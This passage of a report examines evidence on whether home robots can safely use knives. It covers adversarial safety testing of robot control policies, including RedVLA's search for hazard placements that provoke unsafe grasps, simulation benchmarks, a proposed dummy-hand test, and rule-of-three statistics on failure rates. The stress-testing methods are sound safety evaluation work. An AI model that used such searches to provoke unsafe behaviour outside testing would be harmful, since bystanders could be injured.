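Testers can also search for the positions where a hazardous object is most likely to cause an unsafe event. In *RedVLA* (April 2026), Zhang and colleagues first ran a policy in an ordinary simulated scene and recorded where the gripper travelled and closed. They then put one hazardous object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, in one of those places and checked that the robot could still complete the task. If the unsafe event didn't occur, the program moved the object about a centimetre towards the gripper's path and tried again, up to ten times.

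They built 135 such scenes and tested six policies, with ten trials per scene. Averaged across the types of scene, the unsafe-event rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA, an older open-source policy, to 95.5% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In 32 of the scenes, the unsafe event was gripping a knife. In those scenes, π0.5 gripped the knife in 95% of trials and completed its task in 81%, so it did both in at least three-quarters of trials. Longer chains of mistakes, such as putting a knife in a microwave and then closing the door, were harder to provoke, with an average rate of 66%.

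These rates are high partly because the program searched for bad positions. Before the search, the same scenes produced an unsafe event in 39–57% of single trials, depending on the policy. Those figures don't estimate how often a home robot would grab a knife, because the researchers had placed the hazards where the gripper was likely to go, but they show that the policies rarely avoided a hazard in their way.

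Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to real Franka robot arms running π0 and π0.5. The robot had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear in a bowl, and it succeeded in over 90% of ordinary trials. They then laid a knife on the cup or the pear, and stood cups in the robot's path in the carrot and pear tasks. The robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of these trials, with ten trials per task.

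Ten trials are enough to show that the fault exists outside the simulator. If the robot grabs the knife nine times out of ten, the true rate in that set-up could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and all of those rates are unacceptable. Ten trials can't show which policy is safer, or how often the robot would do this with other knives and in other kitchens. If the robot had left the knife alone every time, ten trials would have been far too few to show that the fault was absent. The robot was supposed to avoid the knife, so the trials don't show how these policies would behave while cutting.

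### Benchmarks with hands, heat and tight spaces

LIBERO-Safety (Cui and colleagues, June 2026) includes human hands in its scenes, whereas RedVLA has no people. It has 75 tasks in five groups, at three levels of difficulty, and a scene generator varies the objects, lighting, camera angles and starting positions. In four of the groups the robot acts, and any breach of a safety limit ends the trial as a failure, so a trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without a breach. The fifth group tests whether planning models refuse dangerous requests.

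The researchers trained eight policies on demonstrations from the easier two levels, all of them free of collisions. π0.5 had the best overall results:

| π0.5's safe success | Basic scene | Things shifted or moving | Unfamiliar objects, poses or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping an object in a suitable place | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| Working with a person | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 58% | 63% | 57% |
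| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55% | 59% | 51% |

The group of tests with hands in the way had the lowest average score. In the hardest version of these tests, π0.5 collided in 10% of trials. Most of its other failures were harmless, such as hesitating until time ran out. The lowest single score was for gripping objects that lay at unfamiliar angles, which a robot must do to take a knife by the handle from an untidy drawer.

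Safety-specific training made a large difference. In a separate comparison, π0.5 collided in 76% of trials without training on the benchmark and in 60% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. A maker that records all its demonstrations in empty kitchens can expect a similar problem.

Surprisingly, the moving hands were no harder to avoid than the still ones. This result is probably too optimistic, because the hands travel back and forth in a line or round in a circle, and so move more regularly than a child's would. Cui and colleagues accept that simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones.

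*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also published in June, has 66 base scenarios adapted from ordinary two-armed tasks. The researchers added hazards such as hot pans, tightened limits on force and clearance, and required some actions to happen in order, such as steadying a container before pouring. The benchmark has 13 hazard categories. Five are physical: force, heat, space, collisions between the robot's own arms, and the order of actions. Four concern instructions and four concern what the cameras see, and the researchers apply these eight as variations on the base scenarios.

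They report complete results for four policies, all in the form of the carrot table. The last column adds the two unsafe outcomes together.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe-event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 21% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 36% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 49% |

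Heat was the worst physical hazard. OpenVLA-OFT finished safely in 35% of the heat trials and ACT in 12%, compared with 47% and 27% when the hazard was doing things in the wrong order. Limits on space were the second worst. Heat and space limits both require the robot to keep a precise distance from something it shouldn't touch, as it must with a blade near a hand. In a smaller set of ten scenarios, crowded layouts and poor images reduced safety much more than rewording the instruction in ordinary ways did.

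Lyu and colleagues also measure how long the robot stays in a warning zone just outside each limit. In one successful run, a robot lifting a pot spent 62% of the time inside a warning zone or beyond a limit. A similar measure would help with knives, because a blade held 31 centimetres from a hand for ten seconds does not break a 30-centimetre limit, but moving just over a centimetre closer would break it.

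None of the three benchmarks covers a robot using a knife beside a moving person:

| Benchmark | Sharp tools | Contact force | Moving person |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedVLA | Knives and forks as hazards, not as tools in use | Yes, on objects | No |
| LIBERO-Safety | No knife in the published task descriptions | Yes, the grip on delicate objects | A hand on a simple repeated path |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | No category for them | Yes | No |

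### Whether a more skilled robot is safer

Benchmark results differ on whether more capable policies are safer. In RedVLA's scenes, the more successful policies were more dangerous. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97% of ordinary tasks and had an unsafe-event rate of 91%, compared with 77% and 65% for the original. But in tests by Lyu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT had both the most successes and the fewest unsafe events of four policies. On Fan's kitchen tasks, success ranged from 43% to 82% in one group of five policies, while the share of safe runs stayed at around 50%.

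The position of the hazard probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues put the knife where a competent robot will reach, and a clumsy robot may miss the knife for the same reason that it misses the cup. Lyu and colleagues put hazards near the task, where a clumsy robot is more likely to stray into them. Both situations occur in kitchens, where a knife may lie on the chopping board or beside it. A maker therefore can't assume that a software update that makes a robot better at slicing carrots also makes it safer, and has to repeat the hazard trials.

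### From the simulator to the kitchen

Simulation is a good way to search thousands of layouts for movements that bring the blade near a hand, but it is much less reliable once the blade touches something. Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid. *DexNinja* (2026), a paper on training robots to cut, points out that a rigid model of food isn't good enough, because cutting separates the food and changes where the knife touches it.

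Specialised simulators can predict cutting forces after calibration. *DiSECt* (2022) measured the force on a knife as a real robot cut a cucumber, then adjusted a simulator to match, which reduced the average error from over 14 newtons to less than 1. That is accurate enough for predicting how hard to press on a cucumber, but an error just below 1 newton would be more than twice the 0.38 newtons that the ISO pressure limit for a hand allows on 20 millimetres of blade edge. The calibration also required real cuts, which testers can't make on living hands.

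The simulator in *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (2025) reproduced how the force changes between materials, but not the absolute force. Its developers scaled the force readings to 11 levels, and the policy they trained this way still worked on a real robot. This is a good way to teach a robot to cut, but a safety test with a limit in newtons needs the absolute force.

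A policy could also pass every trial in some simulators and still drop a wet knife, because those simulators do not model slipping. *DexNinja* calculates the knife's position from a fixed relation between the robot's hand and the blade, which assumes that the grip is rigid. According to the comparison of cutting simulators in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), two earlier ones, DiSECt and RoboNinja, moved the knife directly, without a hand holding it.

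Even ordinary contact forces are uncertain in simulation. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out short, hard impacts, and most of the excessive forces they recorded on tabletop tasks lasted for a single control step. In a small pilot on a real arm, they judged from video that four of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

Tests on still images can also count a safe movement as unsafe. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gave policies single images of hazards, some of them involving a hand or a person, and nearly all the policies still output a movement. The score depended on the size of the movement, so even pulling away from the hand could count as unsafe.

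*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) added hazards to images of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the predicted video showed the gripper touching a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot behaved the same way when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with physical props. This supports using the video model to find dangerous scenes, but it doesn't show how many the model misses.

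### A physical test with a dummy hand

Trials on a real robot have to use a substitute for either the hand or the blade. With a blunt replica that has the weight, balance and handle of the real knife, testers can study how the robot fetches, carries and puts down the knife. The replica can't cut a carrot, so cutting trials need a real knife, a dummy hand and an enclosure that nobody enters while the robot has power. The test below combines published methods with distances and limits chosen as examples.

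1. **Prepare the dummies.** Use hands of several sizes and skin tones, with and without sleeves, and confirm that the robot's person detector recognises them. Keep some back from the developer, in the same way that Cui and colleagues withheld their hardest scenes from training.
2. **Run the controls.** Have the robot slice carrots with no dummy present, and record its success rate and the path of the blade.
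3. **Test with the replica.** Move a dummy hand towards the robot on a rail at walking speed, 1.6 metres per second, from 1.5 metres away. Vary the direction, and include approaches that the robot's own arm hides from its cameras.
4. **Test with the real knife.** Put a force sensor between the arm and the knife, as the researchers who sliced potatoes and onions did. Fix a silicone hand to the board for constrained contact. For unconstrained contact, hang it from a pendulum with the weight of a forearm, as in the pig-foot experiments.
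5. **Test the safeguards without the policy.** Replace the policy with a script that swings the knife towards the dummy. A policy that happens to be cautious can hide a filter that doesn't work.
6. **Search for the worst cases.** Move the dummy step by step towards the recorded path of the blade, in the manner of RedVLA. Report these trials separately, because their unsafe-event rate depends on how hard the testers searched.

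At 1.6 metres per second, the dummy reaches the board after 0.94 seconds. If the robot takes 0.45 seconds to sense the hand and stop the knife, as in the earlier clearance calculation, the dummy is still 78 centimetres away when the knife stops. The robot then has about half a second to lay the blade flat or cover it. At a child's running speed of 3 metres per second, the robot has only 0.05 seconds to do this, so it would need a guard around the board to pass the test.

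| Unsafe event | How to detect it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The blade touches the dummy | An electrical circuit that closes on contact, with ink on the edge as a backup | No contact |
| The blade is still moving when the dummy is 50 cm away | Motion-tracking cameras | Never |
| The edge is exposed when the dummy reaches the board | Video | Never |
| The handle turns more than 5 degrees in the grip and the robot carries on | Markers on the handle and the gripper | Never |
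| The robot drops the knife, or leaves it unguarded on the counter | Video until 30 minutes after the task | Never |

The electrical circuit is necessary because video can miss a brief touch. A knife moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1.7 centimetres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Luo and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against people who watched 240 videos without seeing the automatic result. The people's scores mostly agreed with the automatic ones, but the researchers note that short contacts and small breaches of the minimum distance are hard to see.

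A robot can meet every criterion by making the knife safe and then freezing whenever it sees the dummy. The control trials, with nobody nearby, show whether the robot is also useful.

The test treats any contact as a failure, whatever its severity, because the depth of a cut in silicone doesn't show how bad a real wound would be. A hand on a rail also doesn't behave like a child, who might suddenly change direction, grab the knife or pull the robot's arm, so some trials should use irregular movements copied from recordings of real children. A clean result applies only to the robot, software, gripper and knives tested. If any of them changes, the tester should repeat at least the trials that the change could affect.

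## How much evidence is needed before a robot may use a knife alone

A robot could pass the dummy-hand test 300 times in a row and still touch someone with the blade several times a year. Passing every test only puts an upper limit on how often the robot is likely to fail, and that limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true chance of a harmful event in one use of the knife. If the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without a harmful event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

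(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no harmful event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound per use | One home, one use a day | 10,000 homes, one use a day each |
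|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Three to four events a year | 100 events a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One every 2.7 years | Ten a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | One every 27 years | One a day |
| 11 million | 1 in 3.65 million | One every 10,000 years | One a year |

The last column matters to a maker because it can sell many robots quickly. 1X, for example, took 10,000 orders for NEO in five days. An injury rate that one family would hardly notice could still mean that someone is injured every day across all the homes with the robot.

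Running thirty thousand trials is feasible. If each trial takes five minutes, ten robots working eight hours a day would finish in about a month. Eleven million trials would take the same robots 31 years.

One harmful event in the 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the tester would need roughly 47,000 trials in total to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The maker can fairly restart the count from zero only after fixing the fault, because repeated restarts without a fix would eventually produce a clean run by luck.

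The bound also depends on what counts as one trial. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless. But if slicing a carrot takes 50 movements, 99% reliability per movement leaves a 39% chance of at least one mistake per carrot. To keep harmful mistakes below 1 in 10,000 carrots, the robot could make no more than about one per 500,000 movements. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but Li and colleagues warn that a single perception failure can cascade through a long sequence of actions.

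### Success rates in unfamiliar homes

Figure's Helix 2.5 trials are the largest published test of a learned policy in homes it had not seen. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, so the true success rate in similar trials probably lies between 52% and 61%. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had trained the model on all three chores elsewhere, as 华尔街见闻 explains. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the model matched the success rate its predecessor, Helix 02, had reached at a single site where Figure had collected data, and it needed only half as much adaptation data. That is a big advance in skill, but it is very weak evidence about safety with knives, and would be even if the robots had been cutting food. If all 420 trials had passed without a dangerous event, the upper bound on the rate of such events would still be 1 in 140 trials.

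The best results from 2025 rest on fewer trials. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and gave partial credit for progress. It reports that in unfamiliar mock rooms, the robot put the requested object in the right place 83% of the time when the object was of a familiar type. Some of the robot's mistakes would be more dangerous if it were holding a knife. For example, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and could block its view of a child's hand in the same way.

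The company's newer model, π0.7, can slice a whole courgette and peel carrots and cucumbers about as well as policies trained for those jobs alone. It often succeeds in more than 90% of trials on tasks it was trained on, and in 60–80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. But the cutting and peeling scores measure progress through the task, so they don't show how often dangerous events occur.

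Robots are more reliable in warehouses than in homes. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, interviewed roboticists who put the reliability of some warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. One example, Amazon's Vulcan arm, works in an area without people. Of the household tasks Rivière and Denain assessed in February, cooking had the widest gap between what robots had demonstrated and the full job.

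These success rates may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the benchmarks' tasks in August, and on 43% by late November. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully finishes one in ten. Playground, which sells evaluations, projects that this will rise to about nine in ten within a year if the recent pace continues. Even then, showing that dangerous events happen in at most 1 in 10,000 trials would take 30,000 trials without one.

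### Why clean trials may not add up

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the uses that follow. Homes break this assumption, because a glass worktop or a low window may confuse the robot every time it works in one particular kitchen. Figure ran an average of 14 trials in each home. If outcomes in the same home have a correlation of 0.1, an invented but modest value, a statistician divides the number of trials by

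1 + (14 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.3,

which leaves the equivalent of about 183 independent trials.

If a maker runs all 30,000 trials in one test kitchen, the result covers only that kitchen. The rule of three also applies to the number of homes tested. If testers find no dangerous layout in 30 homes, up to about 10% of all homes could still have one. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 homes with no dangerous layout found.

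Software updates can make test results out of date. Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies in Playground's index came out in the last three months, so a maker who spends a month on knife trials may finish just as a new version replaces the tested one. Physical Intelligence reports that its models became significantly more reliable for one company's customer work with each generation from π0 to π0.6. But a policy that is better on average may still have a new fault when it works near people's hands.

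Evidence about parts outside the policy, such as a guard over the board or a protected force cap, stays valid longer than evidence about the policy itself. This is a strong reason to base most of the safety case on those parts, so that a policy update requires hundreds of new trials instead of tens of thousands.

Ordinary use also includes very few of the situations in which the robot is likely to injure someone. If a hand comes near the moving blade in one use in 100, then 30,000 ordinary uses include only about 300 such encounters. Even if no one is injured in any of them, the upper bound on the risk is 1% per encounter. The maker could truthfully advertise a bound of 1 in 10,000 uses, but for a family whose four-year-old comes over every time the robot starts cutting, the risk could be as high as 1% each time.

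### Ways to need fewer trials

Testers can run far fewer trials if a dummy hand approaches the blade in every one. If a hand comes near the blade in one ordinary use in 100, then by the same arithmetic 300 clean trials with the dummy give the same bound as 30,000 clean ordinary uses. That bound is 1% per encounter, or 1 in 10,000 uses. It holds only if hands come near the blade that rarely and the dummy is at least as hard to avoid as a real person. In a home where a hand comes near the blade in one use in ten, the same trials support a bound of only 1 in 1,000 uses. The trials also miss harm that doesn't need a hand near the blade at the time, such as a cut from a knife that the robot left on the counter.

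Near misses are more common than injuries, so a tester can measure their rate with fewer trials. Say the blade comes within 5 centimetres of the dummy in 6 of 3,000 trials, and that one near miss in 20 would end in contact. The estimated contact rate is then

6/3,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 10,000.

Because six is a small number, the 95% upper bound is about twice as high, at roughly 1 in 5,000. The estimate also depends on the figure of one in 20, which the tester needs separate evidence for and which may change. For example, a filter that stops the arm from drifting towards people would prevent many near misses, but it might not protect a hand that the camera never detects, where there may be no warning before the cut. Near misses are therefore better for finding faults than for proving that a robot is safe.

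Testing each layer of protection separately could reduce the number of trials the most, but only if the layers fail independently. If a safety filter misses one hand in 100, and a separate monitor independently misses one in 100, both will miss only one hand in 10,000. About 300 trials of each layer without a miss could then replace 30,000 trials of the whole system. This calculation isn't valid if both layers use the same camera, because their failures won't be independent.

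Suppose something blocks that camera's view of the hand in one encounter in 200, and both layers always fail when it does. The rest of each layer's misses have separate causes, which account for about another one in 200. The chance that both layers fail is

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005,

or about one encounter in 200. This is 50 times worse than the multiplication suggested, and nearly all of it comes from the blocked camera. A third layer that relied on the same camera would hardly help. A physical guard would, because it works whether or not anything detects the hand. A second camera helps if it looks from a different angle, but steam or a power cut could still disable both.

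Testers can look for shared causes of failure by covering the camera, dimming the lights or delaying the images, then checking which protections still work. A maker who claims a very low combined failure rate should be able to show these results.

In a staged release, a maker starts with a few homes under strict conditions and expands the release as uses without incident accumulate. This provides evidence from real kitchens, which no laboratory can fully copy. The approach relies on the early homes resembling the later ones, families reporting what goes wrong, and the software not changing much along the way. If the early buyers were childless adults with tidy kitchens, their experience would be little guide to the risk in a home with toddlers.

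Expanding use in stages also exposes people to whatever risk the earlier trials failed to rule out. After n uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful events is 3/n per use, so another n uses could still bring three harmful events. To keep the number expected at that bound to one, each new stage can be only a third as large as all the uses so far. Going from 300 uses to 30,000 would then take about 16 stages, even if no harm occurred. No company is likely to expand that slowly, so the early stages need protections that limit how severe an injury can be, such as an enclosed slicer, before the maker allows an open blade.

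A staged release also needs a reliable way to record near misses, because without that data it only slows the launch. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in the systems needed to learn from every failure. Cass has a commercial interest in making this claim, since iMerit sells data services.

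### Comparing the robot with a human cook

People often cut themselves, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from a robot. Gary Smith, an American researcher on child injuries, used the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's sample of hospitals to estimate that US emergency departments treated about 434,000 knife injuries a year between 1990 and 2008. Where the record gave the type of knife, 36% of the injuries involved kitchen knives. If that share held for all the cases, about 156,000 injuries a year involved kitchen knives.

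The United States had about 105 million households on average in those years. If each used a kitchen knife once a day, the rate was

156,000 / (105 million × 365) ≈ 1 in 245,000 uses.

By the rule of three, a maker would need about 735,000 clean trials to show that its robot is no worse than a human cook. The estimate is rough, because many households use a knife more than once a day and the data are old. It also leaves out cuts that people treat at home, so a tester should compare it only with robot injuries that need professional treatment (S2 and above). If the tester counted every time the robot's blade touched someone but only the cook's hospital visits, the robot would look worse than it is.

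A more serious difficulty is that everyone a robot cuts is a bystander. Two-thirds of the injuries in Smith's study were to fingers and thumbs, as one would expect if most people cut their own hands. A cook chooses to pick up the knife and can slow down when she is tired, but a bystander may be a four-year-old who hasn't agreed to the risk.

A child's risk from the robot is better compared with how often a cook accidentally cuts someone else. That is surely much rarer, though Smith's totals don't list such injuries separately. If we assume, purely for illustration, that they make up one injury in 20, the human rate would be about 1 in 5 million uses, and showing that a robot matched it would take about 15 million trials without an injury. People also tend to accept more danger when they choose it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that the public accepts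 voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than imposed ones. Later researchers disputed his method and the size of the gap, but few people would accept as much risk from a neighbour's robot as from using a knife themselves.

A strict standard for bystanders can leave a household worse off. A woman with weak hands who lives alone may cut herself often. If a robot takes over the chopping, she is still the person at risk, so it is reasonable to compare the risk from the robot with the risk of chopping by herself. Denying her the robot to protect children would make no sense if no children visit. A sensible rule would require the robot to cause no more serious injuries in total than the people it replaces, and no more injuries to bystanders than a human cook does. The second requirement is much harder to meet in a family kitchen, which is another reason for banning the robot from using a knife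 while a child is there.

### Incidents and disclosure

Few injuries from home and humanoid robots have been documented, and the well-known ones did not involve knives. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. In June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a small child at a display in China. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, says the kick hit the child's stomach. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, says it hit the chest and describes it as accidental. Widely shared clips draw attention to an incident, but a report that gives the force, the software version and the cause is much more useful.

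No number of clean trials can show that a robot is completely safe, which is the standard Ulanoff understandably wants met before robots are allowed near people. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3/n, which never reaches zero, so somebody has to choose a rate that is low enough.

Chess robots are less publicised but offer a closer parallel to the carrot example. At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a robot arm gripped and broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who had reached for the board before the robot finished its move. An official of the Russian chess federation said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules. But it is foreseeable that a child will reach in too early, so a risk assessment should cover it.

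The absence of known knife injuries is weak evidence of safety, because very few households have a robot that could hold a knife and nobody outside the companies knows how often those robots have used one. Without the number of uses, a count of zero injuries does not put an upper limit on the injury rate.

Companies may also know about dangers that the public doesn't. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure scaled back a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would show in court that his allegations were false.

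The lawsuit alone doesn't establish which account is right. If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, it was a near miss that a tester would want to count, and the public heard of it only because an employee went to court. The American duty to report hazards to the regulator applies to products on sale, so it may not cover an event in a company's own laboratory.

Makers could settle much of this by publishing, for each test, the number of uses, the definition of a harmful event, the number of such events and the software version. Figure already has some useful data, since it recorded as a failure any of its 420 home trials in which a person stepped in for safety. If it listed those interventions separately, outsiders could calculate an upper bound on the risk.
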